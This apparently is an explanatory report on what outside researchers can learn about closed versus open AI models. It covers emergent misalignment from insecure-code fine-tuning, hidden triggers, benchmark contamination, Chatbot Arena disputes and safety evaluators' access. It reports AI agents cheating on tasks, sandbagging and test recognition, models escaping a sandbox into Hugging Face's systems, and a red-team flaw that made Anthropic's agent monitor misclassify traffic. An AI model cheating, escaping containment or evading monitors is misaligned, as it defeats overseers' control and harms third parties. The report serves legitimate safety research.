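The researcher writes a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The researcher uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a job. OpenAI adjusts the weights on its own servers and returns a private model name, which begins with "ft:" and includes the names of the base snapshot and the customer's organisation. The researcher can then use that name to prompt the fine-tuned model like any other.

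Customers control three main training settings: the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. OpenAI chooses all three automatically unless the customer sets them. The multiplier scales a default that the company has picked:

learning rate = multiplier × provider's default

A paper that reports a multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't tell readers how large the training steps were. The basic method is also unclear. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes OpenAI's service as full fine-tuning of all the weights, but OpenAI's guide explains only that the company uses the examples to update the weights. OpenAI also runs automatic moderation checks, and customers have reported jobs that failed at that stage. Researchers can therefore study harmful training data only if the data pass these checks.

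| What the researcher wants to do | OpenAI's fine-tuning API | Own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the training examples | Yes, if they pass the provider's checks | Yes |
| Set the passes, batch size and relative learning rate | Yes | Yes |
| Choose which weights to train, and how | No | Yes |
| Save versions during training | After each pass, for the last three passes | After any step |
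| Compare activations before and after | No | Yes |
| Give the trained model to another team | No, there is no file to share | Yes, if the licence allows it |

Researchers can run a good experiment even if they control only the data. They can train two copies of the same model with the same settings on two datasets that differ in one respect. Any settings the provider hides should also be the same in both jobs, so they shouldn't explain a difference between the two models. Hidden settings are a problem when someone compares a closed model with an open one, because the two may also have been fine-tuned differently.

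Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, which lets them test whether later training undoes earlier training. OpenAI eventually added a way to train reasoning models by grading their outputs, which addressed one of David Krueger's complaints about GPT-3's API.

### Training GPT-4o on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the insecure-code result in early 2025, and Nature published the study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without warning the user. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.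 For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained only code.

The researchers used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither dataset produced the effect. This suggested that the model was learning from the assistant's apparent deception of the user, rather than from code or security flaws as such.

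The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better estimate but still high for a model that should never give such answers.

Betley and colleagues also trained open-weight models, and among these the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other groups later found low rates in open models of similar size. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports 2.1% to 4.8% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the prompt format, and about zero after training on secure code. Jerry Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Craig Dickson in which nine open models averaged 0.68%, compared with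 0.07% without the training. The studies used different methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But a group with access only to small open models could easily have dismissed a rate below 1% as a curiosity. The GPT-4o results showed that the effect could be large in a model the public was using.

Large open-weight models have since caught up in this respect too. Costa and Vicente trained two closed and two open models on the same secure and insecure code. They asked each the eight selected questions 30 times and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

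| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Secure minus insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-4.1 changed the most, but Qwen3.5 changed about as much as GPT-4o. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because training on secure code also damaged the models. It cut Qwen3's coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6, while GPT-4o's fell only from 99.5 to 98.4. Costa and Vicente trained the Qwen models with LoRA at a learning rate they chose, but let OpenAI make the equivalent choices for the GPT models. The damage may therefore come from the training setup rather than from the models.

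### Model size and the timing of misalignment

Open weights let Schreiber and Goldstein test many more models and watch the training as it happened. They first replicated the GPT-4o experiment, then trained 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 sentence beginnings to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model grade the completions. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs.

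Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect across 13 models. One of the 13 is GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, so they used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation rose to 0.90, but this time all 12 models they trained became misaligned. A 2025 study by Edward Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion weights.

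Saved checkpoints showed when the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 and was still no less aligned than a copy trained on secure code, but its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment became detectable. Stopping early would have avoided most of the harm, though this didn't work for the medical advice, where task learning and misalignment developed together.

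Nobody outside OpenAI could watch GPT-4o this way. With 6,000 examples in batches of four, the standard recipe takes 1,500 steps. That is only one pass through the data, so the API saves only the finished model. A customer could train separate models on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, but these would be different runs, not stages of one run. Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The result fits their explanation that overtraining causes the harm, but it doesn't show when the misalignment began.

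### Measurements inside the models

In the study that used medical advice to create drift of known strength, Kaplan varied the share of harmful training examples and recorded the models' activations. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B's share of aligned answers on the self-interest questions fell by about 5 percentage points when 25% of the training data were harmful, 15 points at 50% and 43 points at 100%. With reasoning on, there was no detectable fall until the harmful share reached 90%. The activations shifted steadily with the harmful share throughout, so the change could be detected in them even when it didn't show in the answers.

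OpenAI's researchers made internal measurements on GPT-4o itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They then worked in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after training on bad data, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become.
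2. They took the top 1,000 and strengthened each one artificially in the original GPT-4o, to see which made its answers malicious.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models, to see whether the answers improved.

The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. In their account, training on insecure code strengthens the imitation of unpleasant characters, who are more likely to write such code, and the model also adopts their other habits.

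A competing explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the safety training a model already has. Kaplan takes this view, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more. Wang and colleagues found unusually direct evidence against a simple version of this explanation when they trained a GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. Only OpenAI has that version, but outsiders can run a similar test on open-weight base models. There the evidence favors the explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.1's base model was less affected than its assistant version, though the difference was clear in only one of two runs. Neither comparison settles the question, because a model without refusal training has still learned to be a helpful assistant, and a base model differs from an assistant in much more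 than safety.

Costa and Vicente propose that the training also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play. They had all four of their models answer questionnaires in 100 roles, and the answers became more extreme and less consistent after training on insecure code. To look for a cause, they recorded activations for 1,000 roles, but only in Qwen3, because they could not do this for the GPT models. In Qwen3's last layer, the number of independent directions along which activations varied, relative to the original model, was about 7 percentage points lower after insecure code than after secure code. This is weak support, because the difference averaged over all 94 layers was only half a point and they trained each version once.

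### Hidden triggers in closed models

Researchers can vary how much of the fine-tuning data is of a given kind without open weights, because API customers choose the data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data were insecure code. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

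As a control, Betley and colleagues had trained models on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, and found no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The stated educational purpose had therefore mostly limited when the misalignment appeared, rather than preventing it.

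Dubiński and colleagues also cast doubt on a reassuring result from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred correct examples were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, but the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompts contained hints of code. This doesn't directly refute the earlier result, because the two teams used different data for the repair. Ordinary test questions, without such hints, would have missed the remaining problem. Outsiders could run this check because they could train OpenAI's models as well as query them.

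In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, other researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code data and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and found that training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, and the models that customers have already trained will disappear with their base models:

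| Date | What ends at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New fine-tuning jobs for organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with every fine-tuned version of them |

The July deadline probably excluded many academic groups. A team that trained its models in 2025, published the paper and moved on would have had no reason to keep using them.

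Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Betley and colleagues probably used the same snapshot, since it is the version of GPT-4o that Microsoft also lists for fine-tuning. The other remaining snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, shuts down on the same day, so nobody can repeat the original experiment at OpenAI after that, whichever snapshot it used. Anyone can still use the public training data on another model, but nobody will be able to try a new question on the misaligned GPT-4o, the way Dubiński and colleagues tested theirs.

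The shutdown also affects work on open-weight models. Costa and Vicente used GPT-4o to grade the Qwen models' answers, so other teams will be able to retrain those models but not grade their answers in the same way. They can use a different grader on both the old and new answers if the old ones were saved.

Microsoft is giving customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models on its cloud a little more time. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote for the company that existing customers could keep training the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the trained models until 31 March 2027. New customers had to start by 31 March 2026. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised another year of use after training ends. Researchers can't move a model they trained at OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud because they never had its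 weights, so they would have to train a new one there from the same examples.

### Services that still train models

Google still lets its cloud customers fine-tune a current closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the training data pass Google's checks, a researcher could use this service to test whether fine-tuning on insecure code has the same effect on Gemini.

Research groups without their own accelerators can rent the hardware and software for training open-weight models from several companies. Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, gives customers much more control than OpenAI did. VentureBeat reported that customers can write their own training loop in Python and choose the loss function, while the company runs the computation on its machines. Tinker supports large mixture-of-experts models, and Costa and Vicente used it to train Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. In July 2026,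 Thinking Machines Lab added its own model, Inkling, whose full weights are also public, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Tinker still sets some training options for the customer. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, it set the strength of the LoRA correction and which parts of the network received one. A paper should therefore name the service and the date as well as the settings. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning and varies the rank of the correction, which requires control over these details.

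Kaplan trained both models through another such service, Together AI, then ran them on a rented server to record their activations. If Together AI closed its service, anyone could still download the same base models and train them again elsewhere.

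## What does a benchmark score of a closed model show?

A closed model's benchmark score shows how well the company's whole service did on a set of questions on the day of the test. It doesn't show how much of the result came from the language model itself or whether the model had seen the questions in training, and outsiders usually can't find out. A high score is still useful evidence of what is possible, but it is a poor baseline for judging other people's methods.

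### The credit assignment problem

A closed model's benchmark score measures a whole service, which can contain, besides the model, a hidden system prompt, filters, tools such as web search, hidden reasoning, and a router that sends each question to one of several models. It is difficult to work out which part produced the score, and Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. They cite a 2023 study in which access to a calculator improved a system's arithmetic. If one service scores 70% on an arithmetic test and another scores 90%, the second may have a better model or just a calculator. The difference doesn't matter to a customer who needs sums done, but a researcher can't tell from these scores which company's training method teaches arithmetic better.

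Anthropic's current models illustrate how much the parts of a system around the model can affect its score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Suppose a researcher gives both the same 200 hacking tasks (these figures are invented). Mythos solves 150, or 75%. Fable's safeguards block 60 of the tasks, including 45 that the model would have solved, so Fable solves 105, or 52.5%.

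Fable's score better indicates what an ordinary customer could do with the service, while Mythos's score better indicates what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. If the safeguards refuse openly rather than weaken the answer, counting refusals separately from wrong answers would explain most of the gap between the scores. Outsiders know that the two share a model only because Anthropic has announced it. Otherwise, they might have concluded that Mythos was a more capable model.

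The tester's set-up also affects the score. A comment on *How far behind are open models* gives two sets of results for ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 79% when CAISI, a US government testing centre, ran the test and 85% when the benchmark's team did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and about 69%. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's test, which is 17 points behind CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 but about 23 points behind the benchmark team's.

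With open weights, a researcher can run the model on its own, or add a calculator and measure the difference. Michaelov and colleagues point out that companies could also offer a model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Unless they do, researchers can compare closed services as finished products, but they can't say why one does better.

### API and chat scores for the same model

The audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users measured how far two services built on one model can differ. Kirgis and colleagues held 14 conversations in each of four set-ups. The table gives the average points per reply for each kind of behaviour:

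| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, such as reinforcing delusions | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful, such as disagreeing | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help (part of "helpful") | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's harmful score was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API, but only 3.3 times GPT-5's in the chat window. GPT-4o had a better (lower) score in the chat window than through the API, while GPT-5 had a slightly higher one, so researchers can't convert API scores into chat scores with a fixed correction.

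Fourteen conversations is a small sample. GPT-4o's gap of 5.3 points in harmful behaviour has a standard error of about 2.0, so it is probably real. GPT-5's gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.8 and could easily be due to chance. For delusion reinforcement and escalation, GPT-4o's gap was large at the start of a conversation but had closed after about 15 turns, so a test with only a few turns would have exaggerated it.

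One possible cause is routing. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the API did the same. Other possible causes they list include differences in tools and quantisation. They also reached the API through a reseller, OpenRouter, which could have changed something itself. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these mattered, and the answer might not hold for long, since the behaviour of one API name had reversed within two months.

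### Contamination with public and secret training data

A model can score well because its training text contained the test, a problem researchers call contamination. This happens easily, since developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are available.

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Suppose a model answers 740 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the search finds 200 of the questions in its training data. The model answered 180 of those correctly but only 560 of the other 800, so its score on unseen questions is 70%, compared with 74% overall. The leaked questions may be easier, so researchers also need to check how a model that never saw them does on both groups. A search for matching words will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

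*Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) lists tools for searching the training data of BLOOM, the GPT-Neo models and T5. Only the company behind a closed model can run such a search, and it decides how to act on the results. Rogers points out that OpenAI left one large benchmark out of its GPT-4 report because of contamination, but included results on a writing exam for graduate school applicants that it listed as 100% contaminated.

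Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to look for signs of it in the model's answers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. In one, the researcher asks the model to write out examples from a named benchmark in the right format, which it shouldn't be able to do without having seen them. In the other, the researcher gives the model the start of a test item, has it write the rest, and uses a statistical test to judge whether the match is too close to be a coincidence. A third method is to hide a character's name in a short passage from a book and ask the model to fill it in.

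A positive result on a contamination test is good evidence that the model saw the text. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it didn't, for two reasons that Balloccu and colleagues give. Some services filter out answers that closely match their training data. Training on a test can also raise a model's score without the model memorising any question word for word. Even a positive result doesn't show how many points the contamination added. Similarly, Sag notes in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the hidden-name test detects exposure to a text well but measures only a narrow range of a model's abilities.

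Secret training data can mislead researchers even when no test question has leaked. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, even badly. Rogers argues that this would hardly surprise anyone who knew the model had trained on a lot of chess data, since the model would only be predicting plausible moves.

### Test questions that researchers gave away

Writing new questions avoids earlier leaks, but researchers can leak the new questions by testing a closed model on them. Balloccu and colleagues measured how often this happened in the first year of ChatGPT. They found 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 212 of these had properly evaluated one of the models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on ChatGPT conversations, but not on data sent through its API from March 2023 onwards. Balloccu and colleagues therefore counted a paper as leaking data if its researchers had used the chat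 window.

By this measure, 90 of the 212 papers (42%) leaked data. They gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and leaked over 95% of the material in more than half of those datasets. Most of these papers date from before the API for ChatGPT's models came out, when researchers had little choice but to use the chat window. Other researchers kept using it until September 2023, often because it was free.

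The 4.7 million figure is an estimate of what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did. When a paper didn't mention sampling a dataset, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had used all of it. They found no sign that any of the teams had opted out of having their data used for training. They also cite research in which ChatGPT's scores rose on tests it had been exposed to, although general improvements to the model could also explain the rise.

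Some teams also gave ChatGPT the correct answers, either as examples in the prompt or so that it could grade other models. Others tested ChatGPT on new datasets that they never published, so OpenAI may be the only other organisation that has them.

Many of the papers would have been weak even if no data had leaked. Balloccu and colleagues found that 101 of the 212 didn't compare ChatGPT with any open model or older method. Another 88 made the comparison on different samples, typically testing ChatGPT on a small part of the benchmark and the alternatives on all of it. At most 23 papers therefore compared the models on the same questions.

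### Private tests and Llama 4

A test's owners can keep the questions secret so that no developer can collect them from the web. If a model's weights are open, they can run the test on a computer without an internet connection. To test a closed model, they have to send every question to the company that made it. Rogers therefore argues that a test is basically single-use for that developer's models. A contract that forbids training on customers' data reduces the risk that the company will train later models on the questions, but the owners can't check whether the company keeps to it.

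Readers also have to trust the owners, because they can't check the questions for mistakes or confirm that no developer has seen them. That trust is hardest to give when the owner is a developer. For example, Amazon's Ergo got the best score of any open-weight model on Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own internal test.

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type whatever they like, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The test is hard to leak because it has no fixed list of questions, but readers still have to trust that the model on the leaderboard is the one they can use.

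That trust broke down in April 2025 over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the votes, changed its policies and arranged to test the downloadable version. It could arrange that test because Meta had released the weights. A closed model would have had no public file to test.

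### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Three weeks later, a larger dispute began over how companies choose which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena votes and found that some companies had tested many unnamed versions of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no academic group that had tested unnamed versions.

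Choosing the best of several scores produces a gain even if all the versions are equally good. The Arena's scores work like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means winning 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%. Because each score rests on a limited number of votes, it varies by chance around the true value, with a standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of N scores will on average exceed the true value by:

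N = 2: 0.56σ

N = 10: 1.54σ

N = 27: about 2.0σ

Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. A company that entered 27 identical models could therefore expect to gain about 22 points by reporting only the best score.

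*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator LMArena, says that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after a model's release, so new votes gradually cancel out early luck. It puts the gain from this luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

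Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but this part of the paper is less reliable. They put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. The gain is proportional to that spread, so the simulation can't show how much any real company benefited.

New votes don't remove a real difference between versions. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it good if its users help a company find its best model. Willison replied to an earlier version of this defence that companies have an incentive to game the ranking if they can enter dozens of models and hide the losing scores. He added that the public loses useful information about how well the companies are doing. Academic reviewers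 would object too. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, tells its reviewers to watch for results that are the best of an unknown number of trials.

Companies also get data from the Arena, because visitors' questions reach the models through the companies' APIs. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models 8.9%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of the match-ups, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the small company Reka. The Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

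LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the votes, and said the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data help by fine-tuning a model on mixtures with different shares of the data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As LMArena says, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on the data this way.

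Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It promised to state this rule openly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company tested more than 10 versions at once, the resulting score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit developers to about three versions at a time and to publish every score. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the selection themselves, which the provisional label doesn't allow.

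### Closed models as required baselines

Researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, an existing method it should beat. In 2023, reviewers began to ask why papers didn't include ChatGPT or GPT-4. Rogers proposed a rule against this: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

Suppose a team changes how a model handles long documents and scores 80%, while GPT-4 scores 85%. Rogers gives three reasons why the team would learn little from the comparison. OpenAI may already use the same idea, so the team can't say that the two methods differ. GPT-4's lead may also come from its size, more data or a lucky training run. And the test may have been in GPT-4's training data. The same uncertainties would apply if the team scored 90% and claimed that its change was the reason.

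Rogers counts a model as open only if its developer documents the training data, and as reasonably reproducible only if others could in principle train it again from the published code and data. BLOOM meets both conditions, although retraining it would take a supercomputer. Most of today's leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, would not meet them because their training data are private. They can still serve as stable baselines because anyone can rerun them, but researchers can't rule out contamination or explain what produced their scores.

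ACL Rolling Review has adopted a milder version in its guidelines, telling reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". It cites contamination and the lack of information about such models as reasons. Authors may still include closed models. ACL, the association behind these conferences, also encourages authors who need language models to use open and ethically sourced ones.

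Leaving out the strongest systems can mislead readers about what AI can do. On the science tasks in Amazon's results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 70, twice the score of the best open-weight model. A paper that tested only open models and concluded that most of these tasks were beyond current AI would be wrong. La Malfa and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on advanced capabilities often can't avoid commercial services because the best models are available only through them.

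Rogers accepts that a closed model's score can show what some unknown combination of current methods and data achieves. Michaelov and colleagues call this an existence proof, and compare it to the way translation researchers have long used Google Translate as an upper reference point for their own systems. A high score on questions the model hasn't seen shows that a system can do the task, but a low score doesn't show that it can't, because the cause may be a filter or a bad prompt.

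The ACL rule allows this use. A reviewer can fairly ask for the best closed model's score if a paper claims that its method beats every existing system or that no current AI can do a task. If the paper claims only that a change in training improves an open model, the right comparison is the same model without the change.

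## What access do independent safety evaluators get?

Most independent evaluators get the same API as any paying customer. AI companies choose a few organisations to get more, such as unreleased models or a model's raw reasoning. In 2026, some of these organisations began working inside the companies' offices. OpenAI's first agreements of this kind offer much less than the "employee-like" access its chief executive had promised, and they limit what the evaluators can publish.

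### Safety tests through an ordinary API

An API is enough to measure how often a released model misbehaves in situations that a tester has designed. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. These are the rates for five models:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
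| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures matter to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised. The two Google models differ by almost 55 points, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

The rates don't show whether Astra has learned not to cheat or behaves better when it recognises a test, and API customers can't read the reasoning that might show which. Tests like this can also easily miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

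### What black-box tests miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. With white-box access, they can use gradients to search for harmful prompts instead of trying prompts until one works, fine-tune the model to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability, and study its activations to learn why it fails. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

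The co-authors include David Krueger, who had earlier listed the limits of GPT-3's API, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden attempts to work against their developers. Evaluators have an interest in arguing for more access, but an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, so the extra access can only add to what the audit might find. White-box methods can miss failures too, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove a model is safe.

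Not every project needs the weights. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. Insufficient access often limited their work, but the access they needed varied greatly between research areas. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended special research APIs that would give each project the least access it could manage with. The table applies the same idea to some common safety questions:

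| Safety question | Least access that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the released model cheat in a given scenario? | Ordinary API |
| What could it do for someone who got past its safeguards? | A version without safeguards |
| Did it recognise that it was being tested? | Raw reasoning, ideally with activations |
| Did training reward it for deceiving people? | Training data, checkpoints and records |
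| Would the company notice if an agent misbehaved on its own systems? | Monitoring systems, logs and staff |

Companies have given selected testers some of this access for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5 and versions with fewer safeguards. Several of these organisations could also read the model's reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

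The last two questions in the table are harder to answer from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before its release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested.

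An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first two reasons. During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) attributes this and similar incidents at other companies to weak internal controls. Testing a finished product could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during development.

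Charnock and colleagues also describe a flaw that an outsider could hardly have found through an API. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

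### Account bans and safe harbours

Evaluators who have only an ordinary account risk losing it. To find out whether a model will help with phishing, a researcher has to ask it to write phishing emails, which the terms of service usually forbid. The company's automatic systems may be unable to tell the researcher from a criminal. If the company suspends the account, the study stops, and in principle the researcher could also face legal action.

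*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith safety research, provided they followed rules for disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because criminals could pose as researchers, the paper suggests that independent institutions such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent appeals process. It considers companies' own research access programmes an inadequate substitute because the company chooses who takes part.

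*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and colleagues, also proposes a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, and companies would run disclosure programmes modelled on the rewards software firms pay for reports of security bugs. Reports would also go to other affected companies, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others.

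A safe harbour protects researchers who use the access they already have, but it doesn't give them checkpoints or training logs. They generally need a contract to get those, and contracts can restrict publication. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before they publish, and class the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports by METR and Apollo Research that it has approved. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether it rejected others.

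Researchers without a contract are freer to publish but risk losing their accounts. A contract gives researchers more access, but they may not be free to report what they see.

### The pledges of September 2026

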